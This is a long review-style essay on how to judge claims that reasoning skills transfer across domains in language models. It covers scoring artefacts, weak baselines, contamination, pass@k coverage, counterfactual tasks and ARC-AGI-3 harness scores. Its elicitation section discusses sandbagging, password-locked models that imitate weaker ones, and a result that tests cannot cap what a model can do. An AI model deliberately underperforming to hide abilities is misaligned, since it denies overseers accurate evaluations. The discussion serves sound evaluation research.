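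Lyu also didn't decompose any published gain. The prompts were Lyu's own, and Lyu chose to score these questions with programs that look for an answer in the box first. The developers of most of the 7B models had used a program that also reads letters in the text, and with that kind of program the format share was 56%. But the problem could easily affect other published results. In a survey of 18 recent releases, 13 of the 17 multiple-choice results from outside the training domain were scored by extracting answers from generated text.

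A format gain can be useful to users without being evidence that training on mathematics made the model better at science. In one pilot test, the base model gave no readable answer in 45% of its outputs, and learning to give one is a real improvement.

Scoring problems can also exaggerate harm. In Cheng and colleagues' study, the imitation copies of Qwen and Gemma scored 0.0% on one science test, where their base models had scored 42.2% and 36.7%. These copies had learned to reason at length, and many of them may have reached the test's limit of 4,096 tokens before giving an answer. The researchers describe such losses as catastrophic forgetting, but even a model that had forgotten most of its science should get the occasional answer right.

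### Wrong rewards and weak baselines

A mathematics score can rise even when training does not reward correct mathematics. Lyu recounts that Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for including a boxed expression, regardless of its contents. The model's accuracy on MATH500 rose by 13.8 points, about half as much as with a reward for correct answers. The six-domain study by Cheng and colleagues cites similar findings from training with wrong labels, with random labels, and from RL on a single example.

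If a meaningless reward can raise scores in mathematics, it might raise them in other domains too. A model that improves at debugging after RL on mathematics may therefore have only started to write longer or clearer answers, or to use a skill it already had, without learning any mathematics that helps with debugging.

The experiments with several domains partly answer this objection. In Yang and colleagues' study, training on logic raised the logic score from 21% to 98%, while the other three kinds of training left it at 33% or below. All four would have encouraged clear answers, so clearer answers can't explain most of that gain. In Shao and colleagues' own result, too, about half of the improvement required correct rewards. This evidence is strongest for gains within a domain. A meaningless reward might well reproduce gains that appear after every kind of training, like those on MATH500.

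A score can also seem to rise because the experimenter measured the base model badly. In the essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven RL papers. According to Lyu, most of the papers reported base-model scores below the official ones, for reasons that included answer format and the way programs read the answers. An official score isn't automatically the right baseline, since a developer may have chosen prompts that suit its own model. If the baseline uses such prompts, the trained model should also be tested with prompts that suit it.

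Huan and colleagues' planning result shows how much a baseline can matter. They measured 10.7% for Qwen3-14B-Base on ACPBench, whereas Cheng and Huang's team measured 54.3% for the same model on the same benchmark. After RL on mathematics, the two teams' copies finished almost level, at 65.4% and 66.1%. So the gain from mathematics to planning was either 54.7 points or 11.8 points, and the base model accounts for nearly all of the difference. If one puts 54.3 into the Transferability Index in place of 10.7, the index for reasoning outside mathematics falls from 84 to 14 for RL and from 86 to 4 for imitation. (This restores RL's lead, though at a much lower level.)

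### Leaked and familiar problems

Contamination is harder to rule out. The MATH collection, from which MATH500 comes, has been public since 2021, so recent models could easily have seen its problems and solutions in pretraining. A leak alone would raise the scores of the base model and the trained copy alike, so it wouldn't create a gain. But training a model to write out full solutions might also help it recall solutions it had memorised. MATH500 scores would then rise after any kind of training, while scores on program-generated puzzles would hardly move. Yang and colleagues found nearly that pattern. They suggest that the model had learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, which would produce the same pattern, and their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

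One reply is to start from a model whose training data are public, as Maniparambil and colleagues did with OLMo 3, so that sceptics can search the data for the test problems. Another reply is that models can score well without any leaked problems. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) trained models on worked solutions from scratch, without pretraining. The developers of the data had removed close matches to the tests. A 7-billion-parameter model still scored 43% on AIME 2024, and a 14-billion-parameter model scored 51% on a programming benchmark. Models that were also pretrained scored about 8 to 20 points higher.

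This second reply raises another problem for transfer claims. The mathematics models learned from about 3.2 million questions and answers. Removing copies of the test problems from such a collection still leaves a vast number of problems of the same kind, and Hassid and colleagues argue that the models had fitted that kind of task. If so, a model could score highly in both contest mathematics and competitive programming by training on each at that scale, without any transfer between them.

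### Controls

The easiest control is to save the outputs. Anyone can then score them with a second program on a laptop, without further training. Lyu also recommends reporting how often the scoring program finds an answer in the base model's text. If it finds one in 60% of the base model's outputs and 95% of the trained model's, readers have reason to distrust the gain. The token limit needs the same check, since a model that reasons at length can lose points by reaching the limit before it answers.

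Testing the base model fairly takes more judgement. One option is to show every model the required answer format in the prompt. According to Lyu, two studies from 2026 controlled the prompt format and found that part of the gain remained. Wang and Heckel (2026) used RL to adapt every model, including the base model, to the test's format and type of task. The gap between base models and their fine-tuned versions then largely disappeared. Their method may overcorrect, because this training can teach the base model the target skill itself, which would hide real transfer.

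Experimenters need extra training runs to separate the effects of the training's content from its side effects. If they train a model on mathematics and test it on debugging, they should train one control copy on a different subject, with the same number of problems, the same answer format and, if there is a teacher, the same teacher. They should train another on the mathematics problems with random rewards. If the mathematics copy debugs better than the first control, the subject matters. If it also does better than the second, correct mathematics matters, not just practice at writing about it. The debugging tasks should be newer than the base model or generated by a program, and at least one base model should come from outside the Qwen family.

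This experiment takes a lot of compute, because three kinds of training, three runs of each and three model families make 27 training runs. In Cheng and Huang's study, a single RL run sampled 512 problems at each of 200 steps and generated 16 answers to each problem, or about 1.6 million answers. At that rate, the full experiment would need about 44 million, which helps explain why so many studies do only one run per condition. Smaller models would need less compute, but Lyu's 32-billion-parameter pair behaved so differently from the 7-billion-parameter ones that the experimenter would still have to repeat at least part of the work on a larger model.

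## Capability elicitation: when failure does not show that a skill is absent

The controls in those training experiments mostly guard against false successes, such as a score that rises because a model has learned an answer format. But a test can also miss a skill that a model has. A model trained on mathematics may fail at debugging because nothing carried over, or because the experimenter wrote a poor prompt, left out a tool or stopped after one attempt. Capability elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools, repeated sampling or further training.

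### Success and failure

When a model repairs a bug in code newer than its training data, and the repair passes thorough tests, we know that it can repair that bug. When it fails, we know only that it did not repair the bug with that prompt, those tools and that number of attempts.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it exhibit the capability, and a prompt is reasonable only if it doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model can translate single French words may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but may not paste a French–English dictionary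 into the prompt. This definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because nobody can try every reasonable prompt.

A failure is weaker evidence against a skill when the test was less likely to reveal it. In the earlier debugging example without a control, one failure lowers an undecided evaluator's belief in transfer from 50% to 20%. If a poor prompt hides half of the real improvements, the probability of failure when transfer is real rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The Bayes factor then rises from 0.25 to 0.75, and the evaluator's belief falls only to 43%.

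Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a version of this asymmetry that better prompting can't remove. The theory describes models and evaluators by which inputs they can tell apart. A model that can make every distinction its evaluator can make could still answer as if it missed some, and so imitate a weaker model exactly. A model that can't tell two inputs apart has to answer both the same way, and an evaluator who can tell them apart will notice. Testing can therefore establish a minimum for what a model can distinguish, but never a maximum. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume the model is cooperating.

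This result shows what evaluators can't rule out, but not how likely it is. The theory allows a model to adopt any pattern of answers, even if it couldn't work out which answers to give. A small research model that fails at debugging is probably not deliberately underperforming, which is known as sandbagging, but sandbagging is a more serious possibility when the skill is dangerous. The result also doesn't rule out fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters and so, in Mahran's terms, produces a different agent.

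### Eliciting a skill without teaching it

An evaluator who tries hard to reveal a skill may instead supply it, and each of the main elicitation methods can do this in a different way.

| Method | What it could add by itself | A possible check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Facts, hints or a complete method | Give the same prompt to a model known to lack the skill |
| Worked examples | A solution for the model to copy with small changes | Use examples with the same answer format but a different solution method |
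| Tools and scaffolding | Whatever the tool does well, such as exact arithmetic | Put a weaker model in the same scaffold |
| Repeated sampling | Lucky guesses | Read the reasoning behind the rare successes |
| Fine-tuning | New knowledge or skill | Use very few demonstrations, and train a model known to lack the skill on them too |

(Scaffolding is the part of a harness that divides a task into steps, returns the results of each step to the model and lets it try again.)

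Parts of a prompt that are unrelated to the task can affect a model's answers. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. This does not show that the models lacked the ability to answer better, since they gave better answers to other users.

Worked examples are harder to classify, because they show a model both how to present an answer and how to find one. Base models often fail to follow the required format, so researchers commonly put a few solved problems in the prompt. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with RL-trained ones without such examples, in case the examples changed the models' reasoning. Leaving them out made the base models' scores more likely to understate their ability.

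Whether a tool reveals a skill or adds one depends on the transfer claim. If the claim is that a model can do arithmetic, a calculator adds the skill being tested. If the claim is that a software company can use the model to debug its code, a command line is an ordinary part of the work, and withholding it would make the test too hard.

Repeated sampling doesn't change the model, but it makes a lucky correct answer more likely. Someone who guesses at random 16 times on a four-option question will pick the right answer at least once in 99% of cases.

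### Abilities that experimenters hid on purpose

To test an elicitation method, researchers need a model with a hidden ability that they already know about. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them to answer as well as they could when a prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, and compared the result with the model's score when it had the password.

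Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing programs and solving mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from. These small numbers are good evidence that fine-tuning elicited the skills rather than taught them. One program can't contain most of what a programmer needs to know, and the answers to 512 four-option questions carry at most 1,024 bits of information.

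Poor demonstrations worked less well. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below their performance with the password, and more of these demonstrations didn't close the gap. An evaluator without good demonstrations of a dangerous skill could therefore underestimate how well a model can perform it.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs a way to recognise good answers but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining what was wrong with code. It did worse at mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak model, because the locked model then produced too few correct solutions to reward.

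In one experiment, the researchers locked a single model in both programming and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on demonstrations from only one. This usually restored about as much performance across the two domains as using demonstrations from both, even when each domain had its own password. The model already had the skills, and the fine-tuning trained it to stop giving bad answers. Someone who did not know about the locks would have seen programming demonstrations greatly improve the model's mathematics and wrongly concluded that programming skill had transferred.

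A control copy trained on another subject might not expose this mistake. Fine-tuning on a domain that wasn't part of the locking wasn't very effective, so a control trained on such a domain would probably have improved less, making the programming lessons seem unusually effective. Natural models don't have passwords, but a model that has learned to answer carelessly in several domains could behave similarly.

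These recovery results may not apply as well to natural failures. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to do the task well whenever the password was present, which may have left the skill unusually easy to elicit. In a toy task of applying simple functions to numbers, models locked from the start of training did unlock, but they needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked afterwards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which one team of investigators examined ten test models, also warns that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform for their own reasons.

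Later work has tried to build harder tests. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that success on an easily unlocked model shows only that the lock was weak. It also notes that if locking destroys the ability instead of hiding it, a good elicitation method will look ineffective because there is nothing left to elicit.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a "circuit-broken" model as one of its two test cases. The model's makers trained its internal representations, not only its answers, to change when the password was missing, assuming this would make it harder to unlock. Simply supplying the beginning of a response and letting the model continue still recovered part of the hidden ability in the study's locked models, without any demonstrations or training.

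### What repeated sampling reveals about RL

If RL on mathematics improves a model's debugging, the training may have taught the model a new ability or made it use an existing one more often. Researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities by giving the base model many attempts at each problem.

They use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, the expected value is:

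pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. At large k, pass@k therefore measures coverage, the number of problems the model can solve at all, and hardly depends on how reliably it solves them.

Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models did better on the first attempt, but their base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its RL-trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. They found a similar pattern in programming and in questions about images.

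For example, suppose the base model solves each of two problems on 5% of attempts. After RL, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%, but its coverage at 256 attempts falls from almost 100% to 50%.

The base models' late successes were mostly not lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 school word problems that the base model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They concluded that RL had made the models better at finding solutions the base model could already reach. By contrast, a model trained to imitate the stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every k tested, so imitation had apparently taught it new ways to reason.

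Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object that falling coverage doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. In a typical RL run, the model makes eight attempts at each problem. If only one is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which gives a pass@256 of almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise its coverage, but it can make the model's solutions less varied. The model may then fail on other problems it used to solve, and these losses can hide any gains.

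Chen and colleagues therefore tracked the problems that their base model had failed on all 256 attempts. RL made some of them solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports a similar result, in which a model trained with standard RL could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and newly solved 5.4%. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, coverage rose above the base model's on the harder tests.

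This is a good objection, but "unsolvable" is too strong for the newly solved problems. A base model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Chen and colleagues' final training method also produced only small gains in coverage over the base model. At 256 attempts, the gain was at most 0.4 points on three of four tests. On the fourth, the AIME 2025 contest, coverage rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30.

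Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, report that RL raised a small model's coverage of school word problems at 256 attempts from 94.5% to 96.9%, and they take this as proof that the knowledge was already there. The initial 94.5% supports their claim because the model could already solve most of the problems, but the increase doesn't, because it comes from problems that the model had failed to solve in 256 attempts before RL.

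Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL makes a model more reliable at steps it can already do, which lets it complete longer solutions. If a proof needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it will complete the proof about once in 27,000 attempts. If RL raises the rate to 90% per step, it will succeed about once in eight. For anyone who wants the proof, the model has gained an ability, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

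### Coverage at 1,024 attempts

The team that trained Qwen and Gemma on the same mathematics problems also gave the models 1,024 attempts at each test problem. Cheng and colleagues found that coverage could move in either direction:

| Test | Model | One attempt, before → after RL | 1,024 attempts, before → after RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen | 16% → 33% | 90% → 83% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen | 12% → 24% | 77% → 83% |
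| AIME 2025 | Gemma | 18% → 21% | 67% → 60% |
| BoxNet (planning how to move boxes) | Qwen | 4% → 10% | 34% → 51% |
| BoxNet | Gemma | 9% → 7% | 16% → 30% |

The AIME results are weak evidence. Each contest has 30 problems, and every change in coverage at 1,024 attempts in the table is a difference of two problems. Qwen's changes on the two contests come from four problems, and three of those depend on one to three correct answers in 1,024 attempts. A problem with no correct answers in 1,024 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 0.29%, at 95% confidence.

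BoxNet is more convincing, because Qwen's coverage rose by 17 problems out of 100 and some individual changes were very large. On one problem, Gemma never succeeded in 1,024 attempts before RL and succeeded 749 times afterwards. In one pair of responses the researchers compared, both plans were correctly formatted, but the earlier plan delivered only one of three boxes. There were also large losses. After training on mathematics and programming, a copy of Qwen failed all 1,024 attempts at a programming problem that the base model had solved 375 times.

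RL can widen coverage on some tasks and narrow it on others, and a model can even cover more problems while becoming less reliable on average, as Gemma did on BoxNet. In Cheng and colleagues' theory, RL can produce both effects by changing how often a model uses strategies it already has, so wider coverage doesn't show that RL created a new one. The base model might also have solved the BoxNet problem with a different prompt, because a thousand attempts with one prompt test only that prompt. Still, a rise in success rate from below 0.3% to 73% is a new ability for most practical purposes.

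Scores at large values of k are also meaningless on some tests. Qwen's base model reached 100% on the four-option GPQA questions with 1,024 attempts per question, but random guessing would too.

These experiments used fairly small models. Yue and colleagues' largest had 32 billion parameters, and the other teams' models were similar in size or smaller. Cheng and colleagues cite a study in which longer RL training broadened coverage, so results from short runs may not apply to the much longer runs that leading developers can afford.

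If training on mathematics only makes a model use its existing debugging skill more often, the claim that it improves debugging is still true, and useful to a developer who wants reliable repairs. But the model learned to debug elsewhere, and the same training may do nothing for a base model that lacks the skill. A developer could also estimate the likely gain before training by giving the base model many attempts at debugging. If the skill were dangerous, the base model would already need safeguards, because a patient user who could check its answers could get the same results from it.

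If the training adds abilities, the base model's failures don't reliably predict what the trained model will do, so evaluators have to test again after training. The evidence so far suggests that whether training adds abilities depends on the task and the model. An experimenter should therefore measure debugging success with one attempt and with many, both before and after the mathematics training.

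### How unequal effort creates a false failure

Suppose that a model is equally good at mathematics and debugging. In each domain, 60% of the problems are within its reach and it never solves the others. With a carefully tuned prompt, it solves each problem within reach on 20% of attempts, and with a default prompt on 5%. Its expected scores are then the same in both domains:

| | Default prompt | Tuned prompt |
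| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 3% | 12% |
| 16 attempts | 34% | 58% |

In a hypothetical evaluation, mathematicians spend a week tuning the prompt for mathematics problems, allow the model 16 attempts at each, and record a score of 58%. They then give it one attempt at each debugging problem with the default prompt, record 3%, and report that its mathematical skill has not carried over. When they give debugging a tuned prompt and 16 attempts too, the model also scores 58%, so the 55-point gap came entirely from how they ran the tests.

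Some failures remain even with equal effort. If the model were capable of solving only 5% of the debugging problems, it would score about 5% on the better test, and the evaluators would have good reason to report a large difference.

However, equal effort doesn't always mean identical treatment. Mathematics may need only a prompt, while debugging needs files and a way to run programs, so withholding tools from both would put debugging at a disadvantage. In a training experiment, evaluators also need to put equal effort into eliciting the skill from the control copy, or they may wrongly conclude that the skill transferred.

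### What to report with "no transfer"

A report of "no transfer" should state the prompts, tools, token limits and number of attempts in each domain, and how long the evaluators spent improving the prompts. If they fine-tuned the model, the report should also state the number and quality of the demonstrations. With the same details for the source domain, readers can check whether a 55-point gap could have the same cause as the one in the example.

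The report should also show how the score changed as effort increased. In the example, the tuned-prompt score rises only from 58% to 60% between 16 and 64 attempts, which suggests that more attempts would reveal little. The default-prompt score rises from 34% to 58%, so stopping at 16 attempts would have missed much of what the model could do. If the model fails all n independent attempts at a problem, its success rate on that problem is below about 3/n at 95% confidence, but only for the prompt and tools tested.

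Evaluators can also test their whole procedure on a model whose debugging skill has been hidden behind a password. If the procedure doesn't recover that skill, its failure to find debugging skill in the model under study is weak evidence that mathematical skill did not transfer. Recovering the hidden skill would make that failure stronger evidence, though skills that a model fails to show for other reasons may be harder to elicit than one locked by a password.

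## Tests on altered or unfamiliar tasks, and evidence from inside the model

A high score can also mislead. A model that adds two-digit numbers without error may have a method that works for any addition, or it may have trained on so many ordinary sums that it can handle those and little else. Testing it on more ordinary sums won't show which is true, just as observing more green emeralds didn't solve Goodman's riddle. An evaluator can instead try to find out by altering the task and leaving the model unchanged.

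### Changing the surface or changing the rule

An evaluator can test the same skill on a task that looks different, for example by asking for the same program in another programming language. The evaluator can also make a task look familiar but change its rule so that the usual answer is wrong.

Addition in base 9 is a changed rule. Base 9 has no digit 9, so a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. To add 46 and 35, start with 6 + 5, which is eleven, or one nine and two units. Write 2 and carry 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 makes eight, so the answer is 82. In base 10 the same digits give 81, which is what a model will answer if it ignores the instruction. (An evaluator should leave out sums like 12 + 34, which come to 46 in both bases.)

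In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023; a different Wu from the one with the theorems on finite tests) built altered versions of this kind for 11 tasks and called them counterfactual tasks. They treat a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the input, such as two numbers to add, and w is the set of conditions, such as the base. An ordinary test varies x and keeps w fixed, whereas a counterfactual test varies w. A model with a general method should do about equally well on both versions, provided that the altered one is no harder and the model has understood the instruction. The researchers checked this understanding by asking a much simpler question under the same instruction, such as which number comes next in base 9.

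These are some of the results for GPT-4, in its version of March 2023, when the prompt told it to think step by step:

| Task | What changed | Usual version | Altered version | Comprehension check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting what a program returns | Lists numbered from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises that contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
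| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One rule inverted | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

Half the chess openings were legal, so 53.6% is barely better than guessing.

Difficulty alone is a weak explanation for why GPT-4 does worse in base 9 than in base 10, although Wu and colleagues admit that there may be no objective measure of difficulty. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, both of which programmers use, and did worse in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. A general method for carrying digits should work about as well in base 9 as in base 8.

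However, GPT-4 could do more than recite. When the prompt included 16 worked sums, its accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. Sixteen sums are too few to teach a model addition from scratch, so it must already have had most of the ability. An evaluator would have overestimated GPT-4's skill at addition by testing only in base 10, and underestimated it by testing base 9 only without worked sums. Wu and colleagues also found that scores on the usual and altered versions of tasks tended to rise and fall together. They concluded that ordinary benchmarks are still useful and that a model can both reason and recite.

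### The dispute over analogies

Altered tasks also led psychologists and computer scientists to argue about whether language models can reason by analogy. In a typical problem, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver has to work out how i j k l should change. Most people answer i j k m.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave problems like this to GPT-3 and to 57 students. GPT-3 beat the average student on most types of problem, and Webb and his colleagues concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy without any training for it. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have been reproducing its training data. They wrote variants less likely to be in that data, some with shuffled alphabets, and GPT-3 did much worse than people on them.

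Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version of this test. Each prompt included a made-up alphabet, either the ordinary one with up to 20 letters moved or a list of symbols. On the simplest problems, across all the alphabets, people were right 75.4% of the time, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell sharply as the alphabet became stranger. The hardest problems were not very informative because people and models both did badly on them (26.0% for people and 19.5% for GPT-4).

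Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because a solver has to work out each letter's position in the new alphabet. They said language models are known to count badly, so they tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. The prompt did not mention code, but GPT-4 often used it to look up positions. It solved 70 of 120 problems, and its accuracy was not significantly different from people's. On one type of problem, it usually didn't use code to measure the gap between letters, and it got nine out of ten wrong.

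Lewis and Mitchell countered that a solver only needs to understand what it means for one letter to follow another, not that b is the sixth letter. In their comprehension checks, GPT-4 could nearly always name the letter before or after a given one in a made-up alphabet. This is some evidence against the counting explanation, but naming the next letter is easier than noticing that the change from one string to another involves the next letter. They also pointed out that code helped less with some problems. By Webb and colleagues' figures, GPT-4 with code solved 64 of 80 problems of four types, 6 of 20 that required sorting, and none of the 20 that required repairing a sequence with one wrong letter. But 16 of its 20 wrong repairs followed a different rule that also fits the example, so the answer key partly explains the low score.

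Counting can't explain all of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They also used digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids of numbers with one missing. The original problems always left out the bottom-right number. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. GPT-4 had correctly located the gap in all nine positions when asked directly. However, replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected GPT-4's accuracy, so it could handle some unfamiliar versions of the task.

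The difference may arise because GPT-4 writes from left to right. If the gap comes last, the model only has to continue a pattern, but if the gap comes earlier, it has to fill in something that later numbers depend on. Moving the gap might therefore change the skill a model needs but not the skill a person needs. All tests of this kind have this weakness, because researchers judge whether two tasks require the same skill by thinking about how people would solve them.

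The two sides agree on most of the data. GPT-4 on its own did not make analogies robustly in unfamiliar alphabets, and GPT-4 with code did about as well as people. Whether the code supplied the skill or removed an obstacle depends on which ability is being claimed, as it does for a calculator in an arithmetic test. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately used simple prompts and did not test models trained to reason step by step, so their results don't establish what current models can do. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes a later experiment with a different symbolic task, in which Claude 3 matched people and two other models did not.

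### Which failures remain in newer models

In early 2026, AI models still often gave a familiar answer to an altered question. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) took 30 popular riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one of the originals, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the only explanation needed is that Monday comes three days after Friday.

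| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. About nine in ten of their errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is strong evidence that memorisation caused many of the errors, because if the altered riddles were just confusing, memorising the originals shouldn't have made the altered ones harder to solve.

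The result applies to models answering quickly, since none used an extended reasoning mode and the prompt asked for one answer and a one-sentence explanation. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly avoided the mistake and answered 91% of all the riddles correctly, so not all language models share this failure.

Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 programming problems for *EsoLang-Bench*, all of which the best models could solve in Python and JavaScript. To test the same skill in an unfamiliar form, they then asked models to solve the problems in five esoteric languages, which people invent as curiosities. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, and a Whitespace program consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. With documentation in the prompt and up to five rounds of feedback from running its code, the best model solved 9 of the 80 problems (11.2%) in its best language. None of the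 five models solved any in Whitespace.

The languages are hard by design, so the fall from 100% to 11.2% is weaker evidence against transfer than it looks. An experienced Python programmer might struggle with Brainfuck too. Brainfuck has about 24 times as many public GitHub projects as Befunge-98, another of the languages, yet the best score was 6.2% in Brainfuck and 11.2% in Befunge-98. Unfamiliarity therefore can't be the only difficulty. Giving programmers the same documentation and number of attempts would help show how much of the fall is due to the languages themselves.

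Better tools also changed what models did. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) tested six coding agents on the languages from EsoLang-Bench, with tools for writing, running and debugging programs. Metaprogramming means writing programs that write or change other programs. An agent that writes a Python program to produce Brainfuck code is relying on its skill in Python and may have learned little about writing Brainfuck. Whether that counts as transfer depends on the claim being made, as it did for GPT-4 and the shuffled alphabets.

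Two studies from 2025 found large drops in other kinds of reasoning. In one, *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, RL-trained models were tested on reasoning from premises that contradicted known facts. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the 3-billion-parameter model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. Results from models of this size are weak evidence about the largest models.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) uses "counterfactual" in a different sense, for questions about what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose a program adds a secret number to its input, and the input 3 gave 10. To say what the input 5 would have given, a model has to infer that the secret number is 7 and then add it to 5. OpenAI's o4-mini and Alibaba's QwQ-32B were nearly perfect at predicting the effects of a change when nothing was hidden, but scored below 50% when they had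 to infer something hidden. The harder problems contain an extra step, so the lower scores don't show that the models had memorised the easier ones.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

A test designer can also try to invent unfamiliar tasks, as the ARC Prize Foundation does in its ARC-AGI benchmarks. The early versions were coloured-grid puzzles in which a solver had to infer a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 uses interactive environments, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the plan for hundreds of new ones that would be easy for people and hard for AI. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a system has to explore each environment, work out how it behaves and what the goal is, and then plan. The score reflects how efficiently the system acts compared with people, so a score of 60% does not necessarily mean that it finished 60% of the environments.

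People can solve all of the environments. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. (This is the figure in the April revision of the paper. The original version gave 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, as the best score.) In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%, as the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5*. On 3 September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

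| Harness | GPT-6 Astra's score |
| --- | --- |
| Standard, the same for every provider | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, with context-management features that OpenAI designed | 99.9% |

(Context management determines which parts of a long history the model still has in front of it when it chooses its next action.)

The model and the date are the same, so the 37-point gap comes from the software around Astra rather than from progress over time. With the right software, Astra could do nearly everything the benchmark measures. The 62.7% score therefore doesn't show that the model lacked the reasoning for the rest. A likely explanation is that it lost track of what it had already tried, which better context management would fix.

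The 99.9% score strongly supports the claim that Astra can learn unfamiliar environments under good conditions. It is much weaker evidence that Astra will do so in whatever software a customer uses, because its score fell by more than a third when the software changed. The right figure for comparing Astra with other models is 62.7%, since nobody knows what Claude Opus 5 would have scored with an adapter that Anthropic had designed for it.

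How much the 99.9% shows about general skill also depends on how general the adapter is. If OpenAI's products use the same context management for all long tasks, it is reasonable to treat the adapter as part of the system, like a notebook a person works with. If OpenAI tuned it to these environments, some of the skill comes from the tuning and may not transfer to other tasks. An evaluator could test this by using the adapter, unchanged, on another unfamiliar task.

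OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that the benchmark can no longer measure improvement. ARC Prize uses the standard score for like-for-like comparisons and said that it was not claiming Astra is artificial general intelligence. Both positions are compatible with the results, because a system can saturate a benchmark without having every ability that people hoped the benchmark would represent.

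The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in less than six months is also ambiguous, because models may have become much better at learning new things or developers may have trained them on many similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that the earlier grid puzzles became vulnerable to such training once developers began targeting them with training data. Keeping the test environments secret doesn't prevent this, because a developer can build similar ones.

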